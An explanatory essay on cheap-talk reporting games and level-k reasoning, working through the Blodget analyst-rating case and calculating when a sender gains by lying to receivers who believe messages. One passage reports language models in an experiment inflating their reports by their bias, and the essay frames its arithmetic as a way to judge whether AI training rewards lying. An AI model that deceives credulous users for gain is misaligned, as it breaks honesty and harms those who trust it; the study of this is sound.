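# Lying to receivers who take messages at face value: level-k and cognitive hierarchy models

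## The game, and why lies should fail when nobody is naive

Level-k and cognitive hierarchy models are theories of how people reason about one another in games, where each person's payoff depends on what the others do. Standard game theory assumes that players predict each other correctly. In level-k and cognitive hierarchy models, each player instead relies on a simplified picture of the others that can be wrong. Economists have used these models to explain behavior in guessing games, bets and auctions. They have also used them to explain lying, because the models allow for a listener who takes a message at face value.

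Henry Blodget was the senior Internet analyst at the brokerage firm Merrill Lynch during the technology-stock bubble. In 2003 the US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), sued him, and the facts here come from its *Complaint*. Merrill gave each stock two ratings from 1 (buy) to 5 (sell), the first for the coming year and the second for the longer run. On September 28, 2000, Blodget began covering LifeMinders, an online marketing company, with a rating of 2-1 (accumulate now, buy for the long run). The shares traded at $22.69, and Merrill was pursuing the company's investment-banking business. By early December the shares had fallen to about $4, and Blodget wrote to a colleague, "I can't believe what a POS [piece of shit] that thing is." On December 21 he published another report on LifeMinders and kept the rating at 2-1. The SEC (2003) announced a settlement in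 which he accepted a permanent bar from the industry and a $4 million payment, without admitting or denying the allegations.

It is odd that anyone would act on such a rating, since printing a 2 costs no more than printing a 4 and the motive was hardly a secret. When one institutional client asked Blodget what was interesting about another stock, GoTo.com, apart from the banking fees, he answered, "nothin." Crawford (2019) uses the case in *Deceived while Rational?* to ask why a costless message from someone with different interests would fool anybody.

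By the end, a reader should be able to work out from the payoffs and the mix of believing and sceptical receivers whether a sender gains by lying. The same calculation applies to an AI system whose developers reward it for results in conversation with a partner that never changes, so the reader should also be able to judge whether such a training setup rewards lying.

### The reporting game

Economists treat the Blodget case as a sender-receiver game. The sender knows something and sends a message. The receiver reads the message and acts, and the action affects them both. The message is cheap talk, which means that it costs nothing to send, binds nobody and leaves the receiver no way to check it. Cheap talk can still matter a great deal: as Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, point out, words have no direct effect on payoffs, but they have an indirect one as soon as somebody responds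 to them. (Blodget's ratings were cheap talk only approximately, since they ended up costing him $4 million. The basic model leaves punishment out.)

The version used throughout has five states. The sender observes the state *s*, a whole number from 1 to 5, each equally likely. It could be the quality of a stock, with 5 the best, which reverses Merrill's scale. She sends a message *m*, also from 1 to 5, whose literal meaning is "the state is *m*". The receiver sees *m* but not *s*, and chooses an action *a* from 1 to 5, such as how much of the stock to hold. The payoffs are:

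- receiver: −(*a* − *s*)²
- sender: −(*a* − *s* − *b*)²

Each player loses the square of the distance between the action and their ideal action. The receiver's ideal is *s*. The sender's is *s* + *b*, where the bias *b* is how much higher she wants the action to be, and both players know *b*. If *s* + *b* is above 5, the highest available action, she prefers 5 (with *s* = 5 and *b* = 1, for example, her ideal would be 6). Blume, Lai and Lim (2017), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, give these payoffs for a state that can take any value between 0 and 1. The five-state design, with biases of 0, 1 and 2, follows a laboratory experiment by Wang, Spezio and Camerer that Crawford describes.

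Here is what each action is worth when the state is 2 and the bias is 1:

| Action *a* | Receiver: −(*a* − 2)² | Sender: −(*a* − 3)² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −4 |
| 2 | 0 | −1 |
| 3 | −1 | 0 |
| 4 | −4 | −1 |
| 5 | −9 | −4 |

Neither player wants a 5, but they disagree about whether 3 is better than 2. Crawford reads the Blodget case in roughly this way. The analyst and the investor both want the investor to buy on good news and sell on bad, but the analyst wants the investor to hold the stock somewhat longer than the news justifies.

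### Why the receiver should stop listening

A sender's strategy is a rule for which message to send in each state, and a receiver's strategy is a rule for which action to take after each message. A best response is a strategy that earns the most against a given strategy of the other player. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other, so both players have guessed the other's strategy correctly and neither wants to change their own.

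Honesty fails that test as soon as *b* is 1 or more. Suppose the sender always reports the state and the receiver always believes her. He is doing as well as he can, but she could do better by lying. In state 2, if *b* is 1, she could say "3", get the action she likes best, and earn 0 instead of −1. If he catches on and subtracts 1 from whatever he hears, she says "4". Farrell and Rabin make the general point that if the receiver discounts by *c*, the sender claims *s* + *b* + *c*. No fixed discount stops her from exaggerating by more than he subtracts, at least while the scale has a high enough number for her to claim.

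In a babbling equilibrium, the sender's message bears no relation to the state (she says "5" every time, or picks a number at random), and the receiver ignores it and takes the action that is best on average. With five equally likely states, that action is 3, and his expected payoff is −(4 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 4)/5 = −2. She can't gain by changing her message because he ignores it, and he can't gain by listening because it contains no information about the state. Every cheap-talk game has a babbling equilibrium, including games in which the players want exactly the same thing. Farrell and Rabin think babbling is an absurd prediction in those games, because people who share a language start from what the words usually mean and only then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it.

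Between enemies, though, babbling is the only equilibrium. In a zero-sum version of the game, the sender gains whatever the receiver loses, so her payoff is +(*a* − *s*)². The receiver can secure an average of −2 by ignoring every message and choosing 3. A message he can use must therefore lift him above −2, which pushes her below +2. But if she sends the same message in every state, he has to choose blindly and can average at most −2, so she gets at least +2. In equilibrium, then, she doesn't send informative messages, and he is right to ignore what she does send. *Lying for Strategic Advantage* (Crawford, 2001) starts from the same result for wartime feints such as the one before D-Day, which in the standard analysis carry no information and fool nobody. Communication can also break down when the players are not enemies. The lecture slides in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* give the example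 of a sender who wants the same action whatever the state, as a salesman on commission might.

Crawford and Sobel (1982) proved in *Strategic Information Transmission* that when interests partly overlap, the sender in equilibrium reveals only a range that contains the state. The ranges can be finer when the bias is smaller. In the five-state game, she can reveal at most whether the state is 1 or something higher when *b* = 1, and she can reveal nothing when *b* = 2. The receiver interprets each vague message correctly, so there is no systematic deception.

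Both players do worse under babbling than they would under honesty. With *b* = 2, a sender who told the truth to a receiver who believed her would earn −4 in every state, and he would earn 0. Under babbling, she averages −6 and he averages −2. Sobel (2019) observes more generally in *Lying and Deception in Games* that the ability to lie leaves both sides worse off in games of this kind. The sender would prefer to commit to honesty in advance, but cheap talk gives her no way to do so.

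At Merrill Lynch, Blodget rated no Internet stock a 4 or a 5 in three years, and in June 2000 a colleague described a 2-2 as "still our lowest rating", according to the SEC. An investor who knew this would have read "accumulate" as a poor mark and come to little harm. If all investors had known it, the inflated ratings would have misled none of them, and it is hard to see what Merrill would have gained by inflating them. Crawford adds that equilibrium does not explain the direction of lies. If receivers ignore messages, a sender who wants high actions has no more reason to overstate than to understate, yet people overstate. The *Complaint* also quotes a junior analyst who worried that ordinary retail clients were losing their retirement savings on a stock the group was about to rate too highly. This is evidence that one insider thought some clients believed the ratings, but weaker evidence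 of how clients actually responded to them.

### Levels

Crawford (2024), in *Strategic Thinking*, gives two possible reasons to expect players to be in equilibrium. They may have played similar games often enough to learn what others do, in which case they hardly need to think. Or they may reason their way to equilibrium the first time they play. This is much harder because the reasoning is circular, since the best message depends on how the receiver will read it, and the best reading depends on which messages the sender chooses. Few subjects in experiments manage to do this.

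Level-k models break the circle by starting from level 0 (L0), a simple guess about how the other player behaves before any strategic reasoning. L1 plays a best response to L0, L2 to L1, and so on. In the reporting game, L0 is a truthful sender and a believing receiver, a choice that needs its own defence. Levels are counted from the receiver, so the L1 sender best-responds to the L0 receiver, the L1 receiver to the L1 sender, the L2 sender to the L1 receiver, and so on.

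The levels are better understood as beliefs about other people than as grades of intelligence. An L1 sender can be just as good at arithmetic as an L2 sender, but she expects receivers to believe her message, while the L2 sender expects them to discount it. Crawford stresses that players at every level above zero are rational in the ordinary sense of choosing the action with the best expected payoff given their beliefs, and that only those beliefs depart from equilibrium. L0 players need not exist outside the L1 player's mind. In the games he reviews, none of which include messages, the estimated share of real L0 players is usually zero. So an L1 sender may inflate her report to influence believers who are not there. That choice is rational given her beliefs, but she may earn less than she expected because her payoff depends on how the actual receivers respond.

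A guessing game without messages illustrates the levels. In experiments Nagel published in 1995, groups of 15 to 18 people each picked a number from 0 to 100, and the prize went to whoever came closest to a fixed fraction of the group's average. If the fraction is one half and L0 players average 50, L1 guesses 25 and L2 guesses 12.5. In equilibrium, everyone guesses 0. Crawford reports that none of Nagel's subjects made the equilibrium guess at first, and that guesses clustered near the numbers for the first three levels.

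The cognitive hierarchy model introduced in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games* (Camerer, Ho and Chong, 2004) differs from the level-k model only in that each level best-responds to a mix of all the levels below it. The weights come from a Poisson distribution, a standard formula for counts whose single parameter is the average level. With an average of 1.5, which is close to many estimates, an L2 player believes that 40% of the others are L0 and 60% are L1. She expects an average guess of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 25 = 35, so she guesses 17.5, while the level-k L2 guesses 12.5. In a game with messages, the corresponding receiver gives some weight to the possibility that the sender is simply honest.

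Crawford finds that level-k and cognitive hierarchy models fit the data about equally well, but prefers level-k for two reasons. A cognitive hierarchy player has to know the average level of the other players, and it isn't clear how she would. An average of 1.5 also implies that 22% of people are L0, far more than estimates with a conventional treatment of error find. The second objection is weaker in games with messages, because a person who believes what he reads is much easier to imagine than one who picks numbers at random.

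### Lies that deceive nobody

Sobel defines lying and deception separately. A lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false, so whether a message is a lie depends on what the words mean and what the speaker knows, not on the audience. In the reporting game the sender observes the state, so she lies whenever *m* differs from *s*. A message is deceptive if it leaves the receiver's beliefs further from the truth than another message she could have sent. This means that his beliefs mix those the other message would have produced with beliefs that give the true state zero probability, or consist entirely of the latter.

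Suppose the state is 2 and the sender says "3". This is a lie regardless of how the receiver interprets it. If he believes her, she has also deceived him, because he now thinks the state is 3, and saying "2" would have led him to the truth. If he subtracts 1 from her message, he correctly concludes that the state is 2, so she has lied without deceiving him. Sobel notes that this is usually called puffery. A sender cannot deceive a receiver who ignores messages, so a babbling sender who says "5" every time can lie in four states out of five without misleading anyone.

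A sender can also deceive by telling the truth. If the receiver subtracts 1 from her message and she truthfully says "2", he concludes that the state is 1. By Sobel's definition she has deceived him, because saying "3" would have led him to the correct state. Crawford gives an example from the Chinese novel *Three Kingdoms*, in which a general lights campfires on the road where he is lying in ambush. His enemy thinks the fires are a trick, takes that road, and walks into the ambush.

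Sobel's definition of deception applies to each message separately, so individual messages can deceive even in equilibrium. A sender who sometimes bluffs will sometimes leave a perfectly rational receiver with less accurate beliefs than the truth would have. In equilibrium, though, the receiver correctly judges how often such a message is true. The formal definitions also don't require intent, so they apply to a sender whose intentions nobody can inspect, provided that someone can establish what the sender knew and how its audience would have interpreted the other messages it could have sent.

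## Choose the starting point: a receiver who believes the literal message

In a level-k model, each level above L0 best responds to the level below it, so changing L0 can change what every other level does. In games without messages, L0 is usually assumed to pick each action with equal probability. Crawford (2014), in *Behavioural Economics*, traces this assumption to the principle of insufficient reason, because a player who has not yet thought about the other side's incentives has no grounds for thinking one action more likely than another.

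Crawford takes an example from M. M. Kaye's novel *The Far Pavilions*. Ash is on the run and can ride south, where it is warm, or north into the Himalayas with winter coming. His pursuers must pick a direction without knowing his. If they catch him, Ash loses 2 and they gain 2, and each side gains 1 by going south. Against pursuers who choose at random, Ash averages 0 by going south and −1 by going north, so an L1 Ash goes south. L2 pursuers expect this and go south too. An L3 Ash therefore rides north, as his mentor advises, and escapes.

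The campfire ambush in *Three Kingdoms* has the same payoffs, with an easy main road replacing the south and the awful Huarong Road replacing the north. But in this case the pursuer, Kongming, sends a message by lighting fires. If an L0 pursuer lit fires at random, they would carry no information, and the fleeing general, Cao Cao, would ignore them when choosing his road. Instead, he takes them for a bluff because the military texts recommend a show of force where you are weak.

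A random L0 has the same effect in the reporting game. Suppose the L0 sender picks a number from 1 to 5 at random, whatever the state. She says "5" one time in five whether the state is 1 or 5, so the receiver learns nothing from the message. The L1 receiver chooses 3 whatever he hears and averages −2, as he would under babbling.

If the L0 receiver also acts at random, the L1 sender can't gain by lying either. In state 2 with *b* = 1, the five actions are worth −4, −1, 0, −1 and −4 to her, which averages −2 whether she says "2" or "5". If she breaks the tie at random, her messages carry no information, just like L0's. The next receiver ignores them, so the next sender is also indifferent. The same reasoning applies at every higher level, so no sender gains by lying because messages never affect what receivers do.

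If the L0 sender is truthful and the L0 receiver believes the literal message, an L1 sender gains by lying, because a receiver who believes her exaggeration takes an action she prefers. Limited reasoning therefore lets a sender benefit from lying only if some receiver believes the message, or the sender thinks one does.

### Why start from the literal meaning

Crawford argues that our first reaction to a message in a language we know is to its literal meaning, even if we end up lying or disbelieving. He says this is true even when the message comes from an enemy. His argument for the truthful anchor resembles Farrell and Rabin's point that people start from what words usually mean.

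One of his examples is the video that Osama bin Laden released four days before the 2004 US presidential election, which mostly attacked George W. Bush. Crawford imagines a voter who wants whichever candidate bin Laden doesn't want. If she takes the attack at face value, she votes for Bush. A bin Laden who wanted Bush re-elected, and expected voters to believe him, would therefore attack Bush. CIA analysts reached this conclusion about the video, according to a book by Ron Suskind that Crawford quotes. A voter who saw through that plan would vote for John Kerry, but even she has to start with the literal message in order to reverse it.

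The idea is much older than level-k models, and Crawford credits it to the informal literature on deception. Sun Tzu's *The Art of War* advises a commander who is near to appear far away, which is useful only against an enemy who starts by trusting appearances. The sociologist Erving Goffman described a similar sequence in *Strategic Interaction* (1969), in which an observer takes someone's behavior at face value, the person begins to manage that behavior to influence the observer, and the observer tries to see through the act. These precedents make the anchor plausible, but they don't measure how people think.

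Crawford describes the evidence as limited. Some of it comes from laboratory versions of the reporting game, and some from games in which players announce what they plan to do. Ellingsen, Östling and Wengström ran eight games of the second kind in *How does communication affect beliefs in one-shot games with complete information?* Messages significantly changed both beliefs and behavior, even in games that players could in principle solve without communicating, by repeatedly ruling out bad actions. But existing models had trouble explaining how the more sophisticated senders behaved.

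These results are better evidence against a random L0 than for a truthful one. A receiver might respond to words because he has learned that most people dislike lying, without imagining a naive sender and reasoning upward from there.

### Believers who exist and believers who don't

An L1 sender's payoff depends on whether any receivers actually believe her. Suppose the state is 2, *b* is 1, and she says "3", expecting to be believed and earn 0. If every receiver subtracts 1, she earns −1. If half believe her and half subtract 1, she averages −0.5, and each believer loses 1 compared with knowing the truth. Real believers also give better-informed senders a reason to tell the same lie.

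Estimates from other games don't settle whether receivers who believe the literal message exist. The share of real L0 players in those estimates is usually zero or small, but the label "L0" doesn't mean the same thing in every paper.

In the usual convention, each level best responds to the level below it in the other role. The L1 receiver believes the sender because he best responds to a truthful L0 sender. Papers on reporting games often start counting from a receiver who believes the message, as this analysis does, so their L1 receiver discounts it. Crawford remarks that "the numbering is a convention", and his own numbering varies. In 2014 he described Cao Cao's reasoning as L1 and Kongming's as L2, but in a 2019 lecture he called the same reasoning L2 and L3. Later in that lecture, his L1 receivers best respond to L1 senders.

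Some models keep the truthful L0 sender but have the L0 receiver act at random instead of believing the message. An L1 sender then expects her message to have no effect, so she tells the truth if we assume that senders are honest when they have nothing to gain from lying. The table applies each version to the reporting game, ignoring the ends of the scale.

| Behavior | Numbering used here | Usual numbering, believing L0 receiver | Usual numbering, random L0 receiver |
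|---|---|---|---|
| Sender tells the truth | L0 | L0 | L0, L1 |
| Receiver believes the message | L0 | L0, L1 | L1, L2 |
| Sender adds *b* | L1 | L1, L2 | L2, L3 |
| Receiver subtracts *b* | L1 | L2, L3 | L3, L4 |

In the last two columns, L1 receivers believe what they hear, and L1 is one of the most common levels in experiments. So even if a study finds that nobody is L0, many receivers may still be credulous. These receivers can work out a best response, but they think the sender is honest.

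Crawford calls the choice between a believing and a random L0 receiver "partly semantic", because a truthful L0 sender produces a believing L1 receiver in either case. This is fair for receivers, but the choice changes what each level of sender does, so an analyst who borrows the shares of each level from another study also needs that study's definitions of the levels. Suppose 60% of senders are L1 and 40% are L2. With the usual numbering and a believing L0 receiver, all senders add *b*. With a random L0 receiver, 60% tell the truth and 40% add *b*. In the numbering used here, 60% add *b* and the other 40% add more.

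### When the message is about a plan

Ellingsen and Östling (2010), in *When Does Communication Improve Coordination?*, studied a different kind of cheap talk, in which a player announces what she intends to do. Their L0 player doesn't understand how actions lead to payoffs, so she acts at random and has no reason to prefer one message to another. They assume that any player who is indifferent between messages tells the truth. Even the smallest gain from lying would outweigh this preference for honesty, but the L0 sender sees no gain, so her announcement is reliable and the L1 receiver believes it.

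They apply this to the Stag Hunt, a game in which two hunters each choose between stag and hare. Each gets 9 if both hunt stag and 7 if both hunt hare. If they choose differently, the hare hunter gets 8 and the stag hunter gets nothing. Without messages, an L1 hunter who expects the other to choose at random averages 4.5 from stag and 7.5 from hare. He hunts hare, and so do hunters at every higher level.

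Now let one hunter announce her plan:

- The L1 sender expects the receiver to act at random whatever she says, so she hunts hare and honestly says so.
- The L1 receiver believes what he hears. He hunts stag after "stag" and hare after "hare".
- The L2 sender expects to be believed, so she says "stag" and hunts stag.
- The L2 receiver expects to hear "hare". If he hears "stag", he supposes that it came from an honest L0 sender and hunts stag.

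Two hunters at L2 or above therefore get 9 each, and the sender tells the truth. Ellingsen and Östling note that without the weak preference for honesty, communication would have no effect in their model, and both hunters would get 7.

In the level-k account, the message "stag" persuades the L1 receiver because he assumes it comes from an L0 sender, who isn't scheming. The L2 sender then has a good reason to keep her word, since she gets 9 from hunting stag once he believes her. This result is surprising given the game theorist Robert Aumann's objection that "stag" should persuade nobody, because a sender who secretly plans to hunt hare also wants the other player to hunt stag, which gets her 8 instead of 7.

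In another of their games, the same anchor leads the sender to lie. The sender chooses W or X, and the receiver chooses Y or Z. The first number in each cell is the sender's payoff.

| | Receiver plays Y | Receiver plays Z |
|---|---|---|
| Sender plays W | 3, 2 | 4, 0 |
| Sender plays X | 0, 0 | 3, 1 |

W is better for the sender whatever the receiver does. The receiver wants to play Y against W and Z against X. Without messages, players at L1 and above play W and Y. When the sender can announce her plan, an L2 sender says "X" and plays W. L1 and L2 receivers believe her and play Z, which raises her payoff from 3 to 4 and lowers theirs from 2 to 0. Receivers ignore the message only at L3 and above. Assuming a truthful L0 therefore doesn't mean assuming that people are honest, because whether the higher levels lie depends on what they can gain from being believed.

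Other starting points change these predictions. If some L1 senders think the receiver will copy whatever they announce, those senders say "stag" and hunt stag one level earlier. If the message is a request ("I want you to hunt stag") instead of a plan, an honest L0 sender may reveal nothing about what she will do. Ellingsen and Östling expect the model would then need a receiver who does as he is asked.

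When both players send messages, *Non-Equilibrium Strategic Thinking and the Role of Abstract or Natural-Language Communication* (Crawford, 2017) follows them in using truthful L0 senders and random L0 receivers. *Let's talk it over* (Crawford, 2017) also uses level-k thinking to re-examine conversations between players who want to coordinate but disagree about which outcome is best. It partly supports earlier assumptions about how such players use language.

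Experiments on the Stag Hunt give the theory uneven support. Ellingsen and Östling report that in one study by Cooper and colleagues, both players hunted stag 0% of the time without messages, 53% with one sender and 91% with two. In another study, with somewhat different payoffs, both hunted stag 52% of the time with one sender and only 34% with two. Most of these subjects played several rounds and so could learn, whereas the theory is about how people behave the first time.

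### Can the model fit anything?

If an analyst can choose L0 freely, the model may rule out little behavior. Suppose receivers in the reporting game chose 1 after hearing "5" and 5 after hearing "1". If L0 senders reported the scale backwards, these choices would be the L1 receiver's best response. An analyst might choose this L0 after seeing the data, even though nobody would have proposed it beforehand.

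Crawford and Nagore Iriberri faced this objection over a hide-and-seek experiment. One player hid a prize in one of four boxes labeled A, B, A and A, and another player opened one box. In equilibrium, both players choose each box with equal probability, but 37% of hiders and 46% of seekers chose the third box, the A in the middle. A uniformly random L0 can't explain this, so Crawford and Iriberri used an L0 drawn to the boxes that stand out, the B and the two ends. L1 hiders then avoid those boxes and choose the middle A, and L2 seekers look for the prize there. An L0 that differed between hiders and seekers would have fitted slightly better, but Crawford and Iriberri rejected it because it would have assumed the difference they were trying to explain.

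Crawford and Iriberri's better defense was to test the model on a game they hadn't used to build it. In an experiment by Barry O'Neill, two players each picked an ace, a 2, a 3 or a joker. The ace and the joker stand out, so the same principle fixes L0. In equilibrium, players choose the ace 20% of the time. Over 105 rounds they had chosen it about 22% of the time, and O'Neill suggested that they found aces attractive. But in Crawford and Iriberri's model, one of the two players would choose the ace more than 20% of the time only if at least 60% of people were at L3, or at least 60% at L4, which nobody finds. They guessed that people's first choices would not show the preference for aces, obtained the data, and found that they were right. The model can also explain why the first choices favored the joker, at 56% for one player and 64% for the other, compared with 40% in equilibrium.

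That prediction could easily have failed, so its success is a good answer to the charge that level-k models fit anything. It supports using the same kind of L0 across games, but it isn't direct evidence about truthful senders, because O'Neill's game has no messages. Crawford thinks keeping the same kind of L0 works because L0 reflects psychology rather than strategy. What catches the eye, or what a sentence means, stays much the same when the payoffs change.

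The evidence for truthful anchors is more mixed. Crawford and Iriberri's model of auctions allowed both a random L0 and a "truthful" L0, which bids what it thinks the item is worth. Using both gives the model more freedom to fit the data than using one. In most of the auctions, they classified 59–65% of bidders as L1 players responding to a random L0 and 9–18% as L1 players responding to a truthful one.

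The reporting game gives an analyst less freedom in choosing the starting point, because the messages and the states are the same five numbers and the meaning of an honest "2" is hard to dispute. The analyst can still choose between an L0 receiver who believes the message and one who acts at random. In the example with 60% L1 and 40% L2 senders under the usual numbering, that choice alone changes the predicted share of senders who inflate from 100% to 40%, so the analyst has to make it before anyone looks at the data.

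## Compute the lie at each level and check whether it pays

With a truthful L0 sender and a believing L0 receiver as the starting point, the choices of every higher level follow by arithmetic. It is easiest to ignore the ends of the scale at first, so that the state, the message and the action can be any number. Crawford then gets this sequence:

- The L0 sender reports *m* = *s*, and the L0 receiver chooses *a* = *m*.
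- The L1 sender expects the receiver to believe her. She wants the action *s* + *b*, so she reports *m* = *s* + *b*.
- The L1 receiver expects her to add *b* and takes it off again, choosing *a* = *m* − *b*.
- The L2 sender expects him to subtract *b*. She still wants *s* + *b*, so she reports *m* = *s* + 2*b*.
- The L2 receiver chooses *a* = *m* − 2*b*, and so on.

A level-*j* sender reports *s* + *jb* and a level-*k* receiver chooses *m* − *kb*. If the state is 2 and *b* is 1, senders at levels 0 to 3 say "2", "3", "4" and "5". All four would most like the receiver to choose 3.

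A receiver who knows the sender's level can still recover the state from any of these messages by subtracting *jb*. Crawford describes this as a residue of the truthful L0 that only full equilibrium reasoning would remove.

### When one level meets another

If a level-*j* sender meets a level-*k* receiver, he chooses *s* + *jb* − *kb*, which is *s* + (*j* − *k*)*b*. His ideal action is *s* and hers is *s* + *b*, so their losses are:

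- sender: ((*j* − *k* − 1)*b*)²
- receiver: ((*j* − *k*)*b*)²

The table gives both losses as multiples of *b*², with the sender's first.

| | L0 receiver | L1 receiver | L2 receiver | L3 receiver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 sender | 1, 0 | 4, 1 | 9, 4 | 16, 9 |
| L1 sender | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 4, 1 | 9, 4 |
| L2 sender | 1, 4 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 4, 1 |
| L3 sender | 4, 9 | 1, 4 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

Each player's best level depends on the other's. The sender loses nothing only when she is exactly one level above the receiver, and the receiver loses nothing only when he is at her level. A sender who is too far ahead can do worse than an honest one. Against a believer, an L3 sender loses 4*b*² and an honest sender loses *b*². Too much suspicion also hurts the receiver. An L2 receiver who meets an honest sender loses as much as a believer who meets an L2 sender.

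*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with language models that gives an example of an L1 sender meeting an L1 receiver. The models were given a state between 0 and 1, a bias and the same squared-distance payoffs, and then chose a message. They mostly reported the state plus their bias. When *b* was 0.01, 99.5% of the reports were within 0.002 of *s* + *b*. A receiver fitted to predict the state from these reports learned to subtract the bias. With *b* = 0.12, the sender's median loss was 0.0163, slightly more than the *b*² = 0.0144 in the table. The exaggeration gained the models nothing because this receiver corrected for it. If the receiver had believed the same reports, the models' loss would have been about zero.

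### How big a lie a believer rewards

Suppose the sender overstates by *x* to a receiver who believes her. He chooses *s* + *x*, so she loses (*x* − *b*)². If she had told the truth, she would have lost *b*². Her gain from lying is therefore

*b*² − (*x* − *b*)² = *x*(2*b* − *x*).

The gain from lying is positive only when *x* is between 0 and 2*b*, and it is largest at *x* = *b*, where she gains *b*². At *x* = 2*b*, the action is *b* above her ideal instead of *b* below it, so she gains nothing. With any larger lie, she does worse than she would by telling the truth. For example, if the state and the bias are both 1 and she says "5", a believer chooses 5 when she wanted 2, and she loses 9, compared with 1 if she had said "1".

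If the receiver subtracts *kb*, the best overstatement is (*k* + 1)*b*, and any overstatement less than twice that is better than honesty. The limit exists because the sender wants an action only somewhat higher than the receiver does. A salesman on commission has no such limit, because a bigger claim always earns him more as long as the buyer believes it.

A sender also has a reason to overstate when the listener believes the message but only partly acts on it. Munif, Couthures and colleagues (2026), in *Network-Induced Strategic Communication in Opinion Dynamics*, model people who want their audience to share their opinions, which lie between −1 and 1. Suppose a listener's new opinion is the average of his old one and what he hears, and the sender's best guess of his old opinion is 0. To bring him to her own opinion on average, she has to state twice that opinion. If her opinion is 0.4,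 she says 0.8. If it is 0.7, she would like to say 1.4, but the most she can say is 1.

### What happens at the top of the scale

The five-state game has the same problem at 5. Wang, Spezio and Camerer (2009), in *Pinocchio's Pupil*, worked out what each level does in that game. These are their predictions for a bias of 1, using the same numbering as here:

| Level | Sender's message in states 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | Receiver's action after "1", "2", "3", "4", "5" |
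|---|---|---|
| L0 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| L1 | 2, 3, 4, 5, 5 | 1, 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| L2 | 3, 4, 5, 5, 5 | 1, 1, 1, 2, 4 |
| L3 | 4, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 4 |

The L1 sender would like to say "6" when the state is 5, but she has to say "5", which is also her message when the state is 4. So an L1 receiver who hears "4" knows the state is 3, but one who hears "5" knows only that the state is equally likely to be 4 or 5. His average loss is 0.5 whether he chooses 4 or 5. If he could choose 4.5, it would be 0.25. In the table he breaks the tie by choosing 4, which happens to agree with the formula *a* = *m* − *b*.

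The formula fails at the next level, where an L2 sender says "5" when the state is 3, 4 or 5. If the L2 receiver subtracts 2 and chooses 3, he loses (0 + 1 + 4)/3, or about 1.67 on average. If he chooses 4, the middle of the three states, he loses only 0.67. Crawford points out that an L1 receiver faces the same three states when the bias is 2, so he should also choose 4 rather than 3. *Truth and Deception* (2026) notes more generally that when messages have an upper bound, the senders with the highest states may have no message that sets them apart.

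Each level of reasoning makes "5" less informative. At L0 it means the state is 5, and by L3 it means only that the state isn't 1. Higher levels change nothing further, because an L4 sender facing the L3 receiver would still say "5" in states 2 to 5 and something lower in state 1. This is the equilibrium in which she reveals only whether the state is 1 or higher. Wang and colleagues note that another equilibrium separates 1 and 2 from the rest, but it requires the sender in state 2 to be exactly indifferent between two messages. With a bias of 2, the L3 sender says "5" in every state, so her message is babbling. If the scale had no top, the inflation would keep rising by *b* at every level.

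The ceiling also changes the payoffs. Against a believer with *b* = 1, the L1 sender gets her ideal action in states 1 to 4. In state 5 she tells the truth and loses 1, because she wanted action 6. Her average loss is 0.2, while an honest sender's is 1, so lying gains her 0.8 instead of the *b*² = 1 in the simple formula. The L2 sender loses 0.8 on average, slightly less than an honest sender, though the formula gives both the same loss. The difference arises because the ceiling keeps her from overshooting in state 4.

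Believing a liar can be reasonable if the lies are small enough. The believer loses 0.8 on average against the L1 sender, but would lose 2 by ignoring every message and choosing 3. With *b* = 2, however, he chooses 3, 4, 5, 5 and 5 in the five states and loses (4 + 4 + 4 + 1 + 0)/5 = 2.6 on average, so he would do better to ignore the messages.

### Whether lying pays against a mixed population

A sender often doesn't know which kind of receiver she is facing. Suppose that a share α of receivers believe her and the rest ignore the message, taking the same action whatever she says. Suppose too that this mix is fixed, so no receiver changes his behavior because she has changed hers. (Receivers who know the sender's strategy need a different analysis.)

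She gets the same payoff from receivers who ignore her whether she lies or is honest. Lying gains her *x*(2*b* − *x*) from each believer, so her average gain is α*x*(2*b* − *x*). This is largest at *x* = *b*, where it equals α*b*². If lying carries no penalty, she gains from it on average as long as some receivers believe her, however few.

Now suppose that each lie has a fixed cost *c*, which might stand for the risk of punishment or for discomfort. *Repeated Communication with Private Lying Cost* (2020) uses a cost of this kind. The sender pays it whenever the literal meaning of her message is false, even if the lie has no effect on anyone. Lying by *b* then pays when α*b*² > *c*, or

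α > *c*/*b*².

With *b* = 0.2 and *c* = 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, the threshold is 0.01/0.04 = 0.25, so she lies if more than a quarter of receivers believe her. The threshold is sensitive to the bias because the bias is squared. If *b* is 0.4, the threshold falls to about 6%. If *b* is 0.1, it rises to 100%, and lying only breaks even when everyone believes her. The share of believers affects whether she lies but not her best lie, which is still *b*.

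Near the top of the scale, the threshold depends on the state. In the five-state game with *b* = 2 and *c* = 1, she can overstate by 2 in states 1 to 3. This gains her 4 from each believer, so lying is worthwhile if more than 25% believe her. In state 4 she can overstate only by 1, which gains her 1 × (4 − 1) = 3 and raises the threshold to 33%. In state 5 she has nothing higher to claim.

Sceptics may also discount the message instead of ignoring it. Suppose every receiver subtracts *kb*, but *k* varies between them, with a mean of *k̄*. A receiver with a given *k* costs the sender (*x* − (1 + *k*)*b*)². The average of these squares is smallest when *x* equals the average of (1 + *k*)*b*, so her best message is

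*s* + *b*(1 + *k̄*).

One message can't suit receivers with different *k*, so the sender still loses *b*² times the variance of *k*. If she told the truth, she would lose a further *b*²(1 + *k̄*)², which is her gain from lying.

This means that discounting and ignoring have opposite effects on the sender's incentive to lie. Suppose half the receivers believe her:

- If the other half ignore her, she overstates by *b* and gains 0.5*b*².
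- If the other half subtract *b*, then *k̄* = 0.5, so she overstates by 1.5*b* and gains 2.25*b*².

With *b* = 0.2 these gains are 0.02 and 0.09. In the second case, an honest report would have left the discounters two steps below the action she wants, so she would lose much more by being honest. The discounters' caution also hurts the believers, who now lose 2.25*b*² each instead of *b*². Predicting whether a sender will lie therefore requires knowing how the sceptics respond to a message, as well as how many believers there are.

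If a population contains all of these types, *k̄* is the average among those who respond to the message, and the gain has to be multiplied by their share of the population. If 40% respond, half of them by believing and half by subtracting *b*, the gain is 0.4 × 2.25*b*² = 0.9*b*². With *b* = 0.2, the gain is 0.036, more than three times a cost of 0.01, even though only 20% of receivers are believers.

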